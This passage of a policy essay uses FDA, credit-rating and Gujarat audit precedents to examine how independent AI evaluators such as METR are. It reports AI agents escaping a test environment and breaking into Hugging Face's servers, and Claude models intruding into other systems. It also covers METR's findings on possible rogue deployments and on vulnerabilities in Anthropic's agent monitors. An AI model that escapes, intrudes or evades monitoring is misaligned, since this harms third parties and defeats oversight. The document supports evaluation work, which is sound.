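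*Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) compared these disclosures with almost 16,000 votes over 15 years. Members whose only financial tie was to the company seeking approval were more likely to vote in its favour. Members with ties to several companies showed no such bias, a result that The Milbank Quarterly (2016), which published the study, called surprising. One possible explanation is that an expert paid by several competitors has less reason to please any one of them.

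Other researchers have reached different conclusions. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* reports that members with conflicts under the FDA's narrow definition had a weak tendency to vote for approval, while those with conflicts under a broader definition were significantly less likely to do so. Members' expertise explained their votes better than their finances did. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* and described the evidence on members' votes as mixed.

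The evidence is much more consistent for members of the public who speak at the meetings. About a quarter of them disclosed financial ties, and the odds that these speakers favoured the drug were three to six times those of other speakers. This doesn't prove that money changed anyone's mind, since a company may pay the travel costs of patients who already like its drug. But it suggests that a regulator should ask about the finances of people who volunteer evidence as well as those of its formal advisers.

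Committees can lose expertise when they exclude everyone with a conflict of interest. *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, an earlier version of the paper on narrow and broad definitions, reports that members' average expertise fell sharply after Congress passed a law that effectively kept people with conflicts off the committees.

Disclosure also misses money that arrives through another organisation. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, studied the members who represent patients and consumers on the committees. These members seldom take money from drug companies directly, but many help run advocacy groups that do. At 38% of 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022, at least one representative was active in a group funded by drug companies. At 11% of the meetings, the funding came from the company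 whose drug was under review.

Representatives often did not disclose these roles at the meeting. Even when they did, the public had no official way to learn who funded the group. The relevant section of the FDA's disclosure form, "Other Involvements," takes up about 2% of the form. The FDA can grant a waiver when such a tie might make a member look partial, but it has never published these waivers. Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether the ties changed any votes.

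The gap is much like the one in Congress, where a fellow could name the Horizon Institute as a source of pay without mentioning Open Philanthropy.

### Credit ratings and who pays for them

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors used to pay for ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds instead, and its competitor Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. For those four years, the two agencies rated the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's while investors paid S&P.

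*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) measured the effect of charging issuers by comparing Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, S&P's ratings rose to the same level as Moody's. A general improvement in companies' finances could not explain the change, because it would have raised Moody's ratings as well.

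The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, enough to lower the interest rate on a bond by roughly 0.1 percentage points and save the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds where it had more to gain, such as those likely to bring in higher fees. Jiang and colleagues noted that two studies of more recent mortgage-backed securities ratings were consistent with their results.

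Higher ratings are not necessarily worse, however. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014), which covers the same changes at Moody's and S&P, finds that after the agencies started charging issuers, they became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults than agencies that investors paid. On this view, ratings rose because the agencies had better information.

Higher fees may have paid for more research, made analysts reluctant to lose clients, or both. Ratings rose only where S&P had more to gain, which is some evidence of bias, but those may also have been the bonds on which it did the most extra work. Researchers could at least argue about the ratings' accuracy, because they could eventually see which companies had defaulted.

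### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to make outside evaluators more honest comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to change the rules for some factories and not for others, whereas the studies of drugs and bonds look back at what people happened to do.

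From 1996, the most polluting factories in Gujarat had to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the factory and the regulator. The factory chose the auditor and paid the fee.

The regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the audit reports were unreliable, even though the scheme had sensible safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could not work for the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for false reports. Factories said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but doing the work properly at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

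The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile plants. The researchers chose about half at random for a new system, which had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random. The factory had to accept whoever it got.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
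3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that this could happen but not where or when.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their measurements matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at factories still under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the factories' actual pollution.

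Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke. The colleges' repeat checks found that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of factories at between 75% and 100% of the limit, a range that let a factory pass without looking suspiciously clean. The colleges found only 19% in that range.

The next table covers all the pollutants in the comparison. The figures are approximate and come from the study's regression estimates.

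| | Auditors' readings within the limit | Repeat checks within the limit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New system | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still reported 39% of factories as just under the limit for particles, compared with 14% in the repeat checks.

Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the factories under the new one. Their conduct therefore depended on the terms of the job, and the new system is unlikely to have worked simply by attracting more honest auditors.

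Factories under the new system also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, they polluted 0.21 standard deviations less than the other factories. (A standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary.) Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This makes sense because the regulator saved its harshest punishments for extreme violations. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories at least once. Accurate reports mattered most to the owners who had reason to fear a cutoff.

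Duflo and colleagues estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth about $7,300, though they called these figures far from definitive. They could not separate the effects of the reform's four parts because they had introduced them together. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when bonuses for accuracy began, so the bonuses probably helped. Higher pay alone would probably have done little, because an auditor could have kept the money and continued to invent results.

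The experiment lasted only two years. With more time, factories might have found ways to influence the colleges that did the checking. The researchers also warned that other fields might need different arrangements. For example, it may be better to assign the same auditor for several years where auditors take a long time to understand a client.

### The next employer

The reform in Gujarat took away factories' control over an auditor's fee, but evaluators may also be thinking about their next job. Someone who hopes to move to industry might go easy on possible employers, or might be especially strict to show how good they are.

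deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), followed the careers of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. The lawyers had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. Overall, the results fitted the idea that lawyers who later joined private law firms had enforced the rules more aggressively while in government, but the researchers found signs of leniency in some groups of cases.

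Tabakovic and Wollmann found more worrying behaviour at the US patent office in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018). Examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them, and were also lenient towards other firms that might have hired them. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), found that credit analysts gave inflated ratings to companies they were about to join, but not to the other companies they rated.

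The difference may depend on what the future employer wants. A law firm that defends companies against the government benefits from hiring a lawyer who knows how to win difficult cases. A company that wants a patent or a good rating benefits directly from leniency. An AI company's safety team might value an evaluator with a record of finding serious flaws, while its lobbyists might prefer someone who had stayed on good terms with everyone.

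All three studies are about people who left jobs judging companies to work for companies or their lawyers. The best-known technical recruits of 2023 and early 2024, such as Jade Leung and Geoffrey Irving, moved the other way, from AI companies into government. The findings are therefore more relevant to what these recruits do next than to whether the British government should have hired them.

### How AI testing in 2023 differed

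The researchers in Gujarat found a remedy that worked, which makes it the most tempting model for AI. But the remedy relied on conditions that did not exist when governments started testing frontier models.

| | Gujarat | Frontier AI in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Supply of evaluators | 42 auditing firms in the first year | Very few with experience of testing unreleased models |
| Access | Auditors and checkers could visit the factory | Companies decided who could test a model before release |
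| Standard | A legal limit for each pollutant | No agreed threshold for a dangerous capability |
| Duty to be tested | Factories had to submit an audit or risk closure | No law required outside testing |

Random assignment would have achieved little in 2023, because there were so few experienced evaluators that a government might have had to send a cybersecurity firm to run a biology test on a model. By 2025 the British institute was getting 18 bids for a single contract, so random assignment had become more practical, at least for common types of test.

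**Central payment** was much easier to copy, and Britain had already partly adopted it. The government chose and paid Trail of Bits and Faculty for its own evaluations, so an AI company could not threaten to withhold their fees. But an AI company could still refuse to let an evaluator see its next model, while a factory in Gujarat could not turn away its assigned auditor. An evaluator that needed access therefore had a reason to keep the company happy, even if the company didn't pay it.

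Repeat checks could work better for AI than for pollution in one respect. A factory's smoke changes from day to day, but a second team can run the same test on the same version of a model. The second team would need the first team's tasks, prompts and software, and the company would have to keep that version available.

The harder problem is interpreting a disagreement between the two teams. In Gujarat, auditors and checkers used the same equipment and procedures, so a large and systematic difference was good evidence of false reporting. But when a reader got ChatGPT to do the dog-counting task that ARC Evals' agents had failed, the results differed because the reader had tried a different approach, not because anyone had cheated. For the same reason, a government in 2023 had no reliable measurement to check evaluators' results against, so it could not have paid them for accuracy.

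The lack of a legal duty was probably the most important difference. Factory owners reduced pollution because an accurate report could lead to punishment. Better terms for evaluators would have given officials more reliable information about AI models, but neither the British nor the American institute could block a model's release, so even an honest evaluation might have changed nothing.

Aviation is a closer match for AI companies' tests of their own models. President Biden's executive order relied on developers' own test results, so the government would have depended on company employees for much of what it knew. Those employees had even less responsibility to the government than Boeing's representatives, who at least formally acted for the FAA.

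The lesson about keeping enough in-house expertise therefore applies well to AI testing. Before a government starts relying on outsiders, it needs its own people who can recognise a missing test or an implausible result. Britain's decision to build its own research team was sensible for this reason. It also helps if a company's testers can speak to the government's experts without going through their own managers.

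Aviation's good safety record is less relevant because the FAA had detailed rules and decades of experience, and investigators could examine the wreckage after a crash. AI evaluators had no comparable history to learn from, and any dangerous ability they missed might go undiscovered for a long time.

The FDA's experience is most useful for deciding what to do about advisers with conflicts of interest. Excluding them made the committees less expert even in medicine, which has many qualified people, and would have done more damage in a field as small as AI evaluation. Pham-Kanter's findings don't show that advisers with ties to several AI companies are safe. An FDA committee usually votes on one company's product, so ties to competing companies may cancel each other out. But a decision about which AI risks to test, or how strict to be, can help or hurt all the leading companies at once.

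Shared funders and friendships are the hardest to compare. The advocacy groups on FDA committees show that money can pass through a nonprofit without appearing on anyone's disclosure form, so governments should have asked AI evaluators about their donors as well as their clients. But drug companies, bond issuers and factories wanted favourable results, whereas Open Philanthropy wanted governments to take catastrophic risks seriously. An evaluator hoping for another grant might therefore have been more tempted to exaggerate a danger than to hide it.

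None of the four precedents measures that kind of bias. RAND's finding that chatbots gave no measurable help with planning a biological attack is some evidence that Open Philanthropy's grantees could report unwelcome results. Assumptions shared among friends and colleagues may be harder to guard against than a donor's influence. A second team can catch an exaggerated result by repeating the test, but it won't find a danger that neither team thought to test for.

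## Writing terms that keep an evaluator independent

The same auditing firms in Gujarat reported more pollution when researchers assigned and paid them than when factories did. A government or reader can therefore learn a lot about an AI evaluation from the terms the evaluator worked under, and six of these terms matter most.

| Term | Choice that protects the evaluator | What it costs | Sign that it has gone wrong |
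|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the evaluator | A government, or another body with no stake in the result | Weeks of procedure, and sometimes a poor match of skills | A company drops an evaluator after a critical report |
| Who pays | Someone other than the company, with a fee that doesn't depend on the result | Time spent on fundraising or public procurement | One payer supplies most of the evaluator's income |
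| Who grants access and can withdraw it | A law or contract guarantees access and requires notice before it ends | Companies may offer less if they can't take it back | Access shrinks after bad news |
| Who may publish | The evaluator, though the company may remove secrets if readers learn that it has | Companies may show the evaluator less | The evaluator can't say whether the company removed anything |
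| Who checks the work | A second team with the same access | More staff time, and more people who know the secrets | Nobody else can repeat the main result |
| Which ties the evaluator discloses | Jobs, job offers, investments, close relationships and donors' stakes | Some qualified people will refuse or have to stand aside | A journalist finds a tie first |

An evaluator that insisted on all six protections might get no access. METR, then called ARC Evals, had almost none of them when it tested GPT-4, and it has since gained some by bargaining.

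### Selection and payment

METR does most of its testing with the developer's consent. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports between March 2023 and September 2026, 12 of them done in partnership with the developer. The other three covered Chinese models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, which METR needed no permission to test because anyone can download their weights.

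By autumn 2026, companies were promising to work with more outsiders. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic named METR, SecureBio and Accenture as its own evaluators and said it was talking to others, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. With several evaluators, one can catch what another misses, but Anthropic chose them all. A government without time to assign evaluators could approve a list for companies to choose from, which would at least stop them from picking someone unqualified.

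METR takes no payment from AI companies for evaluations and depends on donations. Its website lists many of its funders, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office.

METR also refuses donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". It used to be open to gifts from employees who weren't senior decision-makers, as long as those gifts made up less than half of its funding. The new rule is stricter, but METR's wording for donors doesn't mention investors or former employees who have kept their shares.

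Apollo Research made the opposite choice about fees. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly, as they are in established industries. Apollo charges clients market rates, which never depend on the results. This is reasonable, because an evaluator that refuses fees needs donors, who can have opinions and investments of their own. But charging clients does give Apollo a reason to keep them happy.

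METR has that incentive too. AI companies give it what it calls "significant free tokens". (Tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes, and companies normally charge for them.) METR uses the tokens for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so a company that stopped supplying them could disrupt work unrelated to that company's models.

METR could probably afford to replace some of this. It raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to *动态*, the Chinese version of its updates page. But money would not buy access to an unreleased model if its developer refused. Anthropic states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR avoids much of the financial dependence by refusing payment. It is harder to see how METR could avoid operational dependence when it studies companies'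 unreleased models and internal records.

### Access that a company can withdraw

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace in its offices, company equipment and access to internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access" the month before, and had compared the arrangement to the way regulators place supervisors inside banks.

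In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that METR was not, because it had too few staff, was too close to Anthropic, and had no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. The last objection is a good one, because a meaningful check needs the kind of authority that bank supervisors have, which banks can't revoke.

But outsiders can be useful even without authority. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests and found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed some records, which contained a fourth incident. The company noticed the gap in August only because it was assembling material for METR, an outside evaluator. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as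 serious.

In early 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities.

The drawbacks of voluntary access are clearest in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR concluded that these agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not have made it very hard to stop.

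To get four competitors to take part, METR let each company drop out silently at any time before the company approved the use of its non-public information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company joined and dropped out. METR also acknowledged that its need for good relationships had affected its judgement. It had "a relatively high bar" for objecting to redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

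Leaving out a weak claim is good practice, but avoiding comparisons is more of a problem for a government, which needs to know which company to worry about. A government that commissioned a similar study could require METR to report every withdrawal. Some companies might then refuse to join, but the public would know they had refused.

### What Anthropic withheld

METR's rights to publish varied even within 2026.

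| METR's work | The company's power over the text | What METR told readers about redactions |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot study of four companies, February to March | It could redact its own non-public information, but had no right to approve the report | METR noted redactions only if it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions |
| Review of Anthropic's case on misalignment, 20 October | Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part | Anthropic redacted nothing |
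| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic, 5 November | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

In the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims that nobody intended them to have. The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do that much harm. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

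Part of the reviewers' criticism depended on examples in the internal version, which the public couldn't see. These examples led them to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers learn that the public report gives too favourable an impression, but not by how much.

The criticism is more credible because Anthropic could have vetoed it and didn't, though that power would have made a favourable review less convincing. This case doesn't show how Anthropic would have responded to a harsher review. Jurkovic and colleagues changed some wording after hearing from the company but none of their conclusions, and they expected better terms in future.

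METR had those better terms by November, when it published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could now tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Anthropic removed more than half of the most informative evidence, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

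The later assessment had better terms than the earlier review but far more redactions, because METR had seen much more confidential material. The number of redactions is therefore a poor guide to how open a company has been. METR's new terms allow it to say whether its conclusion depends on the redacted evidence, which is more useful to know.

METR published a companion review the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

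*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of what a public version can leave out. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate, but it hid how close the estimate was to two and how unsure the company was.

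An official who wanted to know more couldn't simply ask someone at METR, because its confidentiality policy lets staff comment on a company only on the basis of public information. The policy sorts information into six levels and gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". It also warns staff that they can give information away by confirming that METR lacks access to something, or by betting on a public prediction market.

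These rules help persuade companies to share secrets, but they also mean a government needs a written right to see the unredacted report or receive a private briefing. Companies might show METR less if they knew officials would see it too.

Holding such secrets also makes an evaluator a target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public models in March and probed its systems in May. It believed they had obtained nothing sensitive, but treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. A small nonprofit may struggle to defend itself against the kind of attackers who target leading AI companies.

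### Checking the evaluator

METR's secrecy limits checking inside the organisation as well as outside. Only the researchers assigned to an evaluation can see what an unreleased model writes, so most of their colleagues can't review the evidence.

The company can check the draft, since its staff know the systems and will notice factual errors, but they may also ask for kinder wording. One easy safeguard is to publish both versions. In May, when METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise an earlier risk report, it released its original and updated reviews together with a list of the differences. In another review that March, METR (2026) read the passages Anthropic planned to remove from its report and assessed the redactions against four criteria.

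A second evaluator would be a stronger check. SecureBio and Accenture could check METR's work, but only if they repeated some of it instead of studying other subjects. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

Repeating the work is becoming more difficult as evaluators move from testing models to examining companies. METR now proposes to study three subjects at each developer:

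- whether internal incidents point to misalignment, and whether training may be hiding evidence of something worse
- whether the company's AI agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them
- how much AI is speeding up the company's progress

These subjects are important, but assessing them requires a company's internal records. Outsiders can repeat a hacking test on a released model, but they can't check METR's reading of an incident log they have never seen. A government could check it if it had the legal power to demand the log.

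### Friends, donors and a standard with gaps

Evaluators have started to write standards for their own independence. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, produced AEF-1, a set of "minimum operating conditions" for third-party evaluations. METR contributed to AEF-1 and to STREAM, a standard for reporting evaluations, according to METR's *Careers*.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 would allow evaluations that are far from independent. The critique identifies these gaps:

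- The check on employment leaves out recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers.
- An evaluator must disclose that a competitor of the tested company owns part of it, but the standard doesn't expressly forbid the competitor from controlling it.
- The rules on family, friends and colleagues are too lenient.
- A company can use the prospect of future access to influence a current evaluation.
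- Donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

Bak-Coleman illustrates the problem with an invented brother and sister who start an AI company. The brother gives his sister his shares and leaves to set up an evaluation group. Their father, who invested in the company, funds the group through his charity. While the brother is evaluating his sister's model, she offers him a job at four times his salary.

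The story shows what a weak rule might permit, though it isn't evidence that any real evaluator has behaved this way. The job offer would be the easiest gap to close, because an evaluator could also ask its staff about job offers before each project and take anyone who has one off the team. The patent examiners who favoured their future employers are a good reason to ask. Future access is a much harder problem, because an evaluator that discloses its incentive to stay welcome still has that incentive.

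METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its assessments. In one report quoted by Gyges, METR said that some of its staff had "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a research centre it shared with some of those companies' staff. Gyges replied that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside.

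Applying that standard to ordinary friendships would exclude a large part of such a small field. The standard would be more practical if it covered only housemates, partners and close relatives, and only on projects about the company concerned. Apollo already keeps staff with financial interests out of the relevant work. METR could also move to another office, where it would lose some useful conversations but keep its expertise.

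Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have also attacked evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism. A list of donors helps readers judge this complaint, but it doesn't show which dangers an evaluator's staff assume are real.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator also depends on particular people inside the company. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published its findings in late August. METR's technical contact at OpenAI was Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher. By 1 October OpenAI had dismissed Korbak and two colleagues, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

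Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak said OpenAI had told him verbally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. The article quotes him as writing, "Talking to METR was my job."

OpenAI disputes the researchers' account. It said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a "breach of trust". It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct. It did not connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation, and it has not disclosed the specific reasons.

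Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and then failed to remove it when she asked. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring, and said he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

The main disagreement is about OpenAI's policies, which the company calls clear. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that "internal policies were being developed in real time". According to the letter, Korbak had tried to follow the policies as they stood at the time. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the policies or his messages to METR.

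Written terms that clearly listed what Korbak could share might have prevented a breach, if there was one, and would have given him a defence if there wasn't. An agreement with an outside evaluator should name the company's contacts, state what they may share and who decides doubtful cases, and protect them from punishment for answering within those limits. These terms would slow an investigation whenever METR asked for something that wasn't on the list. After a serious incident, a senior manager could be on call to decide such requests the same day.

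Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI for clear rules of this kind. They feared that the company would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or give outside evaluators less access. They urged it to keep a promise its chief executive, Sam Altman, made on 12 September to give evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Even if OpenAI keeps that promise, METR could learn less from it if the remaining employees are afraid to answer questions.
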